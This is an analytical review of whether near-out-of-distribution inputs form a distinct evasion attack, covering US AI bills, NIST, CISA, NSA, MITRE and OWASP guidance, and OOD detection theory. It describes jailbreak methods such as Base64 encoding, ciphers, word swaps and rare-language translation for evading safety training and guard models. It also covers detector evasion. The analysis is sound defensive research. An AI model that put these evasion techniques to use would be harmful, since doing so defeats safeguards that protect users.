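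Congress had three serious bills on civilian AI before it on 4 December 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. An earlier version called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

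None of these bills is law. They target frontier models, so they would be unlikely to affect a baggage scanner or a network-intrusion detector. The new regulator or the evaluators would presumably choose the test inputs. Some outside scrutiny may come sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Where NIST files evasion

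NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed official classification of attacks. It is voluntary and meant for anyone who designs, deploys, evaluates or governs AI. For predictive systems, which include classifiers, it sorts attacks by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy. Evasion comes under integrity because the attacker makes the system give a wrong answer that suits them. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth category, misuse, which covers attacks that get around a provider's restrictions.

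The definition of evasion is fairly narrow. It requires the attacker to modify a test sample so that the result is "similar to the original sample" but changes the model's prediction. A malicious program written from scratch therefore falls outside the definition, because it has no original to resemble.

The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list as evasion are much broader than the formal definition. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Counting these cases as evasion makes sense, since the fraudsters were trying to cause an error and some succeeded. But a tester who copied the formal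 definition into a scope could easily leave out wigs and masks, because they aren't small changes to a few pixels.

The passage closest to engineered near-OOD inputs is in the part on generative AI. Developers train a language model on a vast range of text, then train it to refuse harmful requests using a much narrower range. An attacker can look for a request that falls outside the second range but inside the first, so that the model understands it but does not refuse. Vassilev and colleagues call this mismatched generalization and divide the methods into four groups:

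- encoding the request, for example in Base64;
- changing its characters, for example into Morse code or with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places;
- changing its words, for example by writing "pilfer" for "steal" or splitting a sensitive word into pieces;
- changing the whole prompt, for example by translating it into a less common language.

These are inputs that an attacker deliberately moves outside one part of the training data. But the taxonomy lists them under direct prompting of generative AI and has no matching entry under evasion of predictive systems. Somebody planning a test of a malware detector would have little reason to look under generative AI.

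The taxonomy also uses "out-of-distribution" in two ways. The glossary defines it as data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. Taken literally, that would include almost every input a deployed system receives. It also fits an attacker's file poorly, because the attacker made the file instead of collecting it. In their discussion of theoretical limits, Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial examples may come from the training distribution or may be out-of-distribution, and that detecting the out-of-distribution ones is an important challenge. They treat this overlap as a research problem, not a type of attack.

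The taxonomy classifies attacks, so it reasonably excludes failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. A tester who wants to cover natural shifts therefore needs another document as well. Vassilev and colleagues also advise organisations to consider measures beyond adversarial testing when the stakes are high. They write that testing can block many routes of attack and make attacks harder, but that most defences have no mathematical guarantee.

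### Novel inputs as a reliability problem

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats AI red-teaming as part of ordinary software testing. *AI Red Teaming*, a non-binding CISA blog post by Spring and Bawa from November 2024, defines it as a third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, so a company's own red team would not qualify.

Spring and Bawa discuss novel inputs under validity and reliability, using the example of automatic braking, which has to cope with unexpected pedestrians and slippery roads. They discuss hostile inputs separately, as a case of small changes with large effects. Their example is a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take over a machine by changing one or a few bytes. They use both examples to argue that existing test methods need to be adapted somewhat for AI, but that a drastically different approach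 isn't needed.

Engineers have long tested software against unexpected inputs. In the braking example, the designers set a safety margin partly from the probability of external events such as slippery roads, which do not become more common because the brakes handle them badly. An attacker, however, can make a rare condition common. Testers can therefore reuse the old methods for producing strange inputs, but not the old estimates of how often those inputs will occur.

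NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which CISA, the FBI and foreign partners also endorsed, separates the two problems more formally. Its main risk headings are the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is close to what this reference calls concept drift. The guidance is particularly meant for people who run systems in the Defense Department, national security agencies and defence companies. The NSA encourages but does not require them to follow it.

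The guidance covers adversarial examples under maliciously modified data and describes attackers introducing them "into datasets". The countermeasures there mostly protect training. Anomaly detection, for example, is meant to remove suspicious data before training begins, so it does not address a strange file that reaches a detector already in use. The guidance mentions "edge cases" under statistical bias and gives one line of advice, to identify and mitigate them. A tester looking for advice on a file deliberately made slightly unusual could reasonably look under malicious data, drift or bias.

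### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP manual

Red teams also use guides written by other practitioners, such as ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, and its use is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues draw several evasion cases from it. In one, researchers at Palo Alto Networks evaded a deep-learning detector for the traffic between malware and its controllers. Other researchers found an attack that worked generally against Cylance's malware detector, and another group evaded Proofpoint's email protection by first training a copy of its model to practise on.

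All of these were demonstrations rather than criminal attacks, but they help a team with a limited budget by showing what has worked on commercial products. However, a catalogue of known attacks can't include inputs nobody has tried, and it doesn't cover drift that occurs without an attacker. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) separately urged the US government to keep red-teaming its AI systems throughout their lives, since new vulnerabilities are likely to appear in both old and new systems.

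OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual is also voluntary. It covers models, applications, agents, and interfaces that accept images or sound, and divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases. The descriptions below follow NeuralTrust's (2026) account of the July draft, to which the security company contributed.

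| Phase | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Planning | Sets goals, skills and rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance | Infers the system's design and defences, for example from how it refuses requests |
| Attack surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system |
| Exploitation | Carries out attacks such as jailbreaks and data poisoning |
| Persistence | Checks whether an attack can outlast one chat session, for example in an agent's memory |
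| Impact assessment | Measures what was exposed and how serious it is |
| Reporting | Scores the results so that others can reproduce them |
| Remediation | Pairs each successful attack with a way to detect it, and adds it to future tests |

The reporting phase includes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Stating the number of attempts would prevent some misleading comparisons between jailbreaks. The remediation phase is also valuable, but repeating an old attack shows only whether that attack still works. None of the eight phases is specifically for unfamiliar inputs. A team would most naturally try them during the exploitation phase, if its plan included them.

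Another OWASP guide, *AI security testing*, comes closer to combining the two. The team designs "attack scenarios and edge cases" in one step, but the next step, running the tests, mentions only the attack scenarios.

### Distribution shift and attack compared

| Document | Binding? | Unfamiliar inputs | Hostile inputs | Separate headings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Errors and faults | Inputs designed to cause mistakes | Yes |
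| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, now | Not named | Adversarial testing | Attack only |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Defense Department | Realistic environments | Adaptive adversaries | No |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Natural failures out of scope | Evasion and direct prompting | Attack only, but notes the overlap |
| CISA blog post | No | Reliability | Security flaws | Yes |
| NSA guidance | No | Data drift, and edge cases under bias | Maliciously modified data | Yes |
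| MITRE ATLAS | No | Outside its subject | Catalogue of attacks | Attack only |
| OWASP manual | No | No phase of their own | Exploitation | Attack only |
| OWASP *AI security testing* | No | Edge cases | Attack scenarios | No, designed in one step |

If a guide lists drift and attacks under separate headings, the system's owner may assign them to separate teams. One team might test a malware detector on next month's files while the other tests it on altered versions of known malware. Neither would then test it on malware written from scratch to differ slightly from the training data.

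Researchers disagree about whether inputs engineered to lie just outside the training distribution are a distinct class of attack, but a scope can include them either way. The owner only has to write that the team may build hostile inputs that differ from the training data, whether or not it makes them by altering known samples.

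## When does an input lie just outside the training distribution?

If a scope allows inputs that differ from the training data, the red team has to judge how much a given input differs. Developers never see the training distribution, only a finite set of examples from it, and nobody can tell from those examples alone whether a missing kind of input is impossible or just uncommon.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in earlier work and proposed one for their benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the training distribution has essentially none. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier. The definition applies to whole distributions, so it doesn't settle whether a single file from an attacker is OOD. It also doesn't measure distance, so a distribution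 just outside the training distribution meets the definition as fully as one far away.

### New appearances and new categories

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves the right answers the same, such as a move from handwritten to typed characters. Semantic shift is the arrival of a new category. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of an aeroplane, which a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label correctly. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For a camera system trained only on daytime pictures of cars, a car at night is a covariate shift, a bicycle by day is a semantic shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

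The two shifts usually call for different responses. A blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a classifier should try to label it, and Zhang and colleagues count such images as in-distribution. A system whose only labels are for cars has no correct label for a bicycle, so it should abstain.

This convention suits photographs better than it suits most security systems. A malware detector typically has two labels, "malware" and "not malware", and every file fits one of them. A new family of malware still has the label "malware", so the convention would treat it as a change in appearance and count it as in-distribution. But new families are a large part of concept drift in malware, and a defender would want to know about them. For security work, it is more useful to call an input OOD whenever the training distribution would produce it rarely or never, whichever kind of shift is responsible.

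### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

Most research on closeness uses a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, including aeroplanes, birds and trucks. CIFAR-100 has 100 finer categories, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is the standard near-OOD set and SVHN is a standard far-OOD set. Both CIFAR collections come from the same larger one, so they differ mainly in what the pictures show (semantic shift). SVHN's pictures also look different from CIFAR-10's (covariate shift). *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, classifies sets with only semantic shift as near-OOD and sets that also have obvious covariate shift as far-OOD.

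In practice, the boundary of the training distribution is unclear. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that CIFAR-100's bears and foxes are related to CIFAR-10's dogs and cats, and keeps only the 50 CIFAR-100 categories with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes the borderline images that would be most useful to an attacker. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) describes recent work that treats semantic shift as continuous and sorts test images by degree of shift.

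Near-OOD inputs also aren't always the hardest to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and measured the AUROC of a simple one that flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low.

| Training images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.76 | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-100, the far-OOD images were slightly harder. The large gap on ImageNet-1K is weak evidence that closeness causes difficulty. ImageNet-1K's 1,000 categories were too diverse to sort by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues put the sets on which detectors did poorly into the near group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this split. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) provides better evidence, reporting that three established detectors for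 CIFAR-10 performed between 10% and 21% worse on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN.

Larger models have since done much better. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, reports an AUROC of 0.98 for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 ones, against about 0.96 for people. But the network was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs that covers many of the same objects. The CIFAR-10 images were therefore outside its final training data, but probably within the range of what it had learned from earlier.

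### Low probability density

One way to measure how close an input is to the training distribution is by probability density. A developer fits a density function p to the training data, chooses a threshold λ so that 95% of ordinary inputs have a density above it, and treats an input x as out-of-distribution (OOD) if p(x) < λ. An input just outside the distribution has a density slightly below λ.

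Density is probability per unit of whatever the developer measures, so changing the measurement scale can change which inputs look rare. Suppose a detector looks only at file size, and the natural logarithm of the size in megabytes follows a standard normal distribution. If the developer measures size in megabytes, the density is 0.55 at 0.2 MB and 0.16 at 2 MB, so the larger file looks more unusual. If the developer measures the logarithm instead, the densities are 0.11 and 0.31, so the smaller file looks more unusual, even though the files and their probabilities are the same.

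Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how general the problem is. In one dimension, if an invertible function f converts the old measurement into a new one, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

An invertible change of coordinates f lowers the density of regions it stretches and raises the density of regions it squeezes. Under weak assumptions, some choice of f even makes the density the same everywhere, so that no input looks rarer than any other. This holds even for a perfect density model, so more training data won't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh recommend explicitly building prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly into the method. That is good advice, but following it means accepting that density alone can't define "just outside".

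In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can also be atypical. A 100-dimensional standard Gaussian is densest at its centre, but a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 100, so most samples lie near radius 10, with about 95% between 8.6 and 11.4. The density at the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times the density at radius 10, but the region near the centre has so little volume that the chance of a sample falling within 5 of it is less than one in ten trillion. A density threshold would still accept the centre as the most typical input.

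Glow is a model that can both generate images and compute their density. After training on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to its own training images, although it never generated anything resembling a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) discuss this result in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* and therefore propose flagging inputs whose log-density is far from the average in either direction.

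This test would reject the centre of the Gaussian, but an attacker could still get past it. An input whose first coordinate is 10 and whose other 99 are 0 lies at radius 10, so its density is typical, even though a coordinate ten standard deviations from the mean would almost never occur in ordinary data.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Whether x is more likely to have come from some other source depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. In their example, ordinary and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging inputs that have low density under the true model of ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the ordinary mean far to the left gives about 0.92, because it flags only large values and the OOD inputs happen to be large. The best detector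 therefore depends on where the OOD inputs are, which an attacker can change.

### Distance in a model's feature space

Another approach measures distance between features, the numbers that a neural network computes in its last-but-one layer and then uses to score the classes. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d² = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

Here z is the input's list of features, μₖ is the average list for training examples of class k, and Σ describes how much the features vary, separately and together, within classes. The formula measures distance relative to this variation, so a large deviation adds little to the distance in a direction where the training examples vary a lot.

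This approach is weak because training develops only features that help with the task. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. Measured by this network's features, most dogs were inside the training distribution, even though a person would call them a new category.

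Even when a network has useful features, the developer has to know which ones they are. Li and colleagues improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for detecting a particular OOD set. But those directions made detection of other sets worse, so a developer would need to know in advance what the attacker will send. Detection improves slowly with model size, and the largest model that Li and colleagues tested still had an error of over 5% on a difficult near-OOD set. They call this error irreducible, but they estimated it with a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might do better.

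### A band around the threshold

Suppose a system uses two independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. An input's squared distance from the centre is d² = x₁² + x₂², and the chance that an ordinary input's d² exceeds t is e^(−t/2). A detector that flags inputs with d² above 5.99 therefore flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Cut-offs at this level are common. For example, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) places one at the 5th percentile of scores on held-out ordinary images.

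About 1.4% of ordinary inputs fall in the ring between 5.5 and 5.99, since e^(−2.75) − e^(−2.995) ≈ 0.014. That is about 139 of 10,000 training examples, compared with about 2,170 in a disc of the same area at the centre. A 10-degree slice of the ring would contain about four, and an attacker needs only one slice where the model errs. The detector accepts every input in the ring, although the model has learned little there.

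The situation is almost the same on the other side of the threshold. The ring from 5.99 to 6.5 holds about 1.1% of ordinary inputs. Two inputs in the same direction at 5.98 and 6.00 are only 0.004 apart, and the model has learned equally little about both, yet the detector accepts one and flags the other. Because what the model has learned doesn't change suddenly at the threshold, it makes sense to treat "just outside" as a band around it, where training examples are sparse but inputs still resemble them.

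The threshold also depends on how many false alarms the owner will tolerate. An owner who can review only 1% of ordinary inputs has to raise the threshold from 5.99 to 9.21. This enlarges the accepted area by more than half, but the added region contains only 4% of the training examples.

Sparse training data doesn't guarantee an error. *GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023) calls the region where a network's answers are reasonably accurate its "generalization area", which need not match the region where training examples are common. In some tests, the paper added just enough noise to images to make the network misclassify half of them, and the network still labelled the other half correctly. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary test images. An attacker needs an input that lies outside the generalization area but is accepted by the detector. The band is a promising place to look for one, though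 some such inputs lie well inside the threshold.

### The several training distributions of a language model

A language model is trained in stages, so "the training distribution" can mean several things. Mismatched generalization, in NIST's taxonomy, is a gap between the broad text of pretraining, the first stage, and the narrower examples of safety training. A guard model adds a third distribution because it is trained on its own labelled examples, which may come from another company. An input can be inside one of these distributions and outside another.

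The table gives plausible positions for four requests to a hypothetical chatbot whose safety training and guard model both rely mainly on short English messages.

| Request | Pretraining text | Safety training | Guard model's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain English request for malware | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| The same request in a less common language | Inside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
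| The same request spread over twenty messages | Inside | Possibly outside | Outside |
| A random string of characters | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The random string is the most unfamiliar input in the table and probably the least dangerous, because the model can't extract a request from it. The middle two are more useful to an attacker, because pretraining may cover them while safety training doesn't. Testers who describe a prompt as OOD therefore need to say which distribution they mean.

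In one small example, Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model pretrained on general English text and then trained on a dataset called Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96% of the time on that dataset. They then gave it text from two other datasets, with out-of-distribution detectors set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. The detectors accepted more than 95% of the inputs from one new dataset and more than 92% from the other. The second stage of training had not included this text, but it was still English prose, and the model's confidence barely reflected the difference.

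Everyday traffic is another distribution, which providers normally use to estimate false positives. A legitimate question in a less common language may be as far from the guard model's examples as a harmful one. A provider that blocks unfamiliar inputs will block many honest speakers of that language, but relaxing the threshold for them lets attackers use the language too.

### What a detector can learn from ordinary data

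OOD detectors usually learn from ordinary examples alone, because nobody can collect every possible kind of OOD input. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), examined when this can work. If a share α of the inputs in use are OOD, a detection rule has the overall risk

R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out,

where R_in is its error rate on ordinary inputs and R_out is its error rate on OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a given set of situations if some training algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule in all of them, once it has seen enough ordinary examples.

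Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the set includes every possible situation. For example, suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are OOD. If the OOD inputs all fall between 0.9 and 1, the best rule flags everything in that range, which catches every OOD input but wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones. If the OOD inputs all fall between 2 and 3, the best rule flags nothing below 1. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which rule to choose, however much data it has.

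Overlap causes the difficulty in that example, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when ordinary and OOD inputs never coincide. For fully connected neural networks, it is learnable across all such situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because the number is so large. Even a CIFAR-sized image, with 32 × 32 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits.

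*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that separation between ordinary and OOD inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even for an algorithm that can use any rule and as many examples as each situation demands. But it proves that detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by a known minimum distance τ. The detector can then accept only inputs that are less than τ from some training example. No OOD input can be that close, and with enough examples the accepted region covers nearly all ordinary inputs.

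An attacker has an incentive to violate that assumption. If a malware author can alter a file so that it lies within τ of a harmless training example, the rule will accept it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because benchmarks have convenient properties and contain "average-case" samples. A defender can expect neither from an attacker who selects inputs for their closeness to training examples.

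They also prove that detection is learnable without a gap between the two kinds of input, provided the density of ordinary inputs is smooth enough and the two kinds never overlap. This result is more hopeful for near-OOD inputs, but overlap is hard to rule out. A malicious file and a harmless one always differ somewhere in their bytes, but they can have identical features, and a detector that uses only the features can't separate them.

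Fang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that near-OOD detection may be unlearnable and left its feasibility as an open question. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extended the impossibility results to AUROC and concluded that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere. These theorems rule out a general guarantee but allow excellent results on a particular pair of datasets, such as the 0.98 that Fort reports for the two CIFAR collections. A defender who knows roughly what attackers will send can still build a good detector for those inputs, but it may not work if the attackers send something else.

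## Are inputs engineered to lie there a distinct class of attack?

Engineered near-OOD inputs have the same purpose as other evasion attacks, and attackers can find them with many of the same tools. The case for treating them as a separate class depends on what the usual tests leave out. It has four premises:

1. Held-out accuracy is evidence only about inputs from the same distribution as the training data.
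2. Robustness to small perturbations is evidence only about inputs close to known ones.
3. A real attacker can use any input that still does its job.
4. Some of those inputs are rare in the training distribution and are not close copies of any known input, yet the system misclassifies them and its detector accepts them.

If all four are true, a system can do well on both kinds of test and still be easy to evade.

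### The attacker's target set

The attacker is looking for a member of the set

A = { x ∈ F : V(x) = 1, f(x) ≠ y(x), s(x) < t }.

F is the set of inputs the attacker can make and deliver, and V(x) is 1 if x still serves the attacker's purpose. The classifier's answer is f(x), and the right answer is y(x). The OOD detector gives x a score of s(x) and has a threshold of t. For a malware author, F might be every file a company's email server will accept, and V(x) would be 1 for files that run and steal passwords. The attacker needs only one member of A to succeed.

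A small-perturbation test looks for errors only within a fixed distance ε of known inputs. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An image has 3,072 such values, so the neighbourhood of one image fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷² of the space of possible images, and the neighbourhoods of all 10,000 test images together fill at most about one part in 10³⁶⁹⁰. The test therefore examines very little of the space, but most of the rest is meaningless noise, so this fraction doesn't measure the danger.

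The table sorts inputs by whether someone chose them to cause an error and by whether they are slightly altered copies of a known input.

| | Near a known input | Not near a known input |
|---|---|---|
| **Arising by chance** | Slight natural drift, such as a minor update to a familiar program | Larger natural drift; a new malware family whose author ignored the detector |
| **Chosen to cause an error** | Small-perturbation attack | Engineered near-OOD input, such as a new malware family rewritten until the detector accepted it |

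"Near" in the table means within ε of a particular example. An engineered near-OOD program resembles the training data more loosely, and might have a typical size and structure without being a copy of anything. New malware families appear in both rows because some malware writers test their work against detectors and others don't, and it may not be possible to tell from the finished file whether its writer did.

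*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of both rows in the right-hand column. A system trained on lung scans made before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19, which nobody designed to fool it. Spammers deliberately get explicit images past filters by adding conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle.

### What held-out accuracy shows about other inputs

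Held-out accuracy provides some information about mild drift. If no input is more than c times as common under a new distribution Q as under the training distribution P, the error rate on Q is at most c times the error rate on P. For example, if the error rate on P is 1% and c is 5, the error rate on Q is at most 5%. But an attacker who keeps sending one very rare file makes c so large that the bound is useless.

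A more difficult objection is that attackers may not need unfamiliar inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations increase the number of errors on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

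Engineered inputs may therefore be a low priority for an inaccurate system that allows unlimited attempts. They matter more when the system is accurate or blocks users after a few failures. In either case, the test set attack doesn't fill the gap in testing, because held-out accuracy already measures how well that attack would work.

### Robustness outside the tested neighbourhood

Testers usually report the result of a small-perturbation test as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and after every change of size ε or less that they try. This is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might find a change that the testers missed.

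Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness extends beyond ε, using the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its limit, which allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 30% of the full range. When they left the digits legible but altered the background without restriction, the network's accuracy under this attack fell to zero. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. This second attack required no knowledge of the network's internals.

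Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, varied the images an attack started from while keeping the size of the change the same. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. Small changes produced the attacker's chosen label 22.9% of the time when applied to ordinary test images and 87.9% of the time when applied to images of random noise. For a network with mathematically proven robustness around ordinary images, the figures were 15.1% and 29.1%.

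The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness. A picture of a dog gives the network strong evidence against the label "cat", while noise gives it little evidence for or against any label. Noise is also far-OOD, and few attackers would benefit from getting it labelled as a cat. But some attackers benefit from causing false alarms, and Sehwag and colleagues also made a commercial content-moderation service classify harmless images as objectionable with high confidence.

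*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that changes an image so much that it looks like coloured noise, while keeping the network confident in the original label. On CIFAR-10, a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, while the attacked network still gave all of them the original label. None of the standard defences Borji tried reduced the attack's success, including adversarial training that gave 45% robust accuracy against small changes.

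Whether this is an error depends on what the system should do with an unrecognisable image. A system that ought to abstain has failed, even though its label matches the original. Borji's evidence that people can't recognise the images is weak because the pilot study had only five participants. The attack also depends heavily on white-box access. When Borji made altered ImageNet pictures using one network, a second network gave the original label to only about 10% of them, and to none after larger changes.

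Other evidence suggests that robustness to small changes does help further away. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio

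(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the jth of 3,072 perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all of them. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, and random images lay further from the sets they confidently accepted.

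So the second premise is slightly too strong, because small-perturbation robustness is weak evidence about more distant inputs. But even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, which leaves an attacker ample opportunity. This fits Borji's result, because reducing the number of bad inputs doesn't stop a white-box attacker from finding one.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues that the volume of errors, however it is measured, is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models.

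### What real attackers are free to send

Gilmer and colleagues describe five sets of rules that an attacker might face, listed here from the strictest to the loosest.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | They found no convincing real case |
| Any change that preserves the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
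| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that fools face-recognition cameras without alarming the guards |
| Anything with the required content or function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | An object or image that unlocks a stolen phone |

More than fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a random input and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found this implausible for malware. Malware authors fully control their files, and sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. Spammers also create images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a change against.

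This doesn't show that attackers usually go far from known inputs. An attacker with working malware may find that a small edit is the easiest way to get it past a detector, and a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer. The third premise requires only that attackers are free to go further when a small edit fails, and for most security systems they clearly are.

Researchers who test language models have largely abandoned the limit on perturbation size. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for automated red-teaming, contrasts its task with older research on perturbation attacks, which make bounded changes that preserve an input's meaning. Automated red-teaming creates test cases from scratch and allows any input that produces the harmful output.

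Mazeika and colleagues call this open-ended search a distinct problem. It is a much wider search, but it differs from searching for inputs engineered to lie just outside the training distribution. A plain English request for malware is a valid test case in HarmBench, although most safety training includes many such requests. A team could therefore conduct an open-ended search and still submit mostly familiar inputs.

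### Inputs that the detector accepts

An unfamiliar input that fools the classifier may still be useless to an attacker if the detector flags it. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on OOD inputs and adversarial examples, explains that a detector can stop a careless attack because attack programs often make the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. The changed input is then only just across the classifier's decision boundary, so the classifier's confidence is low, and a detector that flags low confidence will probably catch the input. An attacker can avoid this by continuing to change the input until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer.

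This works against some detectors. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, one detector caught about 85% of unaltered OOD images but missed up to 99.8% of those altered to raise the classifier's confidence. Borji's images also escaped every detector based on confidence. A detector based on distance in feature space caught all of them until Borji designed an attack to evade it too. The fourth premise requires only that some harmful inputs get through, and how well better detectors resist such attacks is a separate question.

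Such inputs seem to exist far from known data as well as near it. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, also changed images drastically without changing the model's answer, and concluded that adversarial examples are spread widely through the space of possible inputs.

There is less evidence for the near-OOD part of that space, because most of these experiments used noise, unrelated photographs or images damaged beyond recognition. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that hostile OOD inputs don't have to be small changes to existing inputs, yet most studies still limit the size of the change. Near-OOD errors should exist, because a detector that passes 95% of ordinary inputs also accepts regions where training examples are sparse. In at least one clear demonstration outside image classification, researchers beat a superhuman Go program by steering it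 into unusual but legal positions.

### On or off the data manifold

Another objection is that small-perturbation examples are themselves OOD, so the supposedly new class already has a test. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared batches of adversarial examples with ordinary data, using handwritten digits, Android apps and medical records. Their test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

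MMD = max over g of [ average of g(a) − average of g(b) ],

where a ranges over one batch, b ranges over the other, and g can be any function from a chosen family. If the batches come from the same distribution, no function in the family should have very different averages on them. The test could reliably identify adversarial batches of between 10 and 100 inputs.

The test could not identify single inputs, which limits what the result shows. A batch containing only a classifier's mistakes on ordinary data would probably look unusual too, even though each input came from the training distribution. Since classifiers make such mistakes, Grosse and colleagues go too far when they argue that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution or the classifier would label them correctly.

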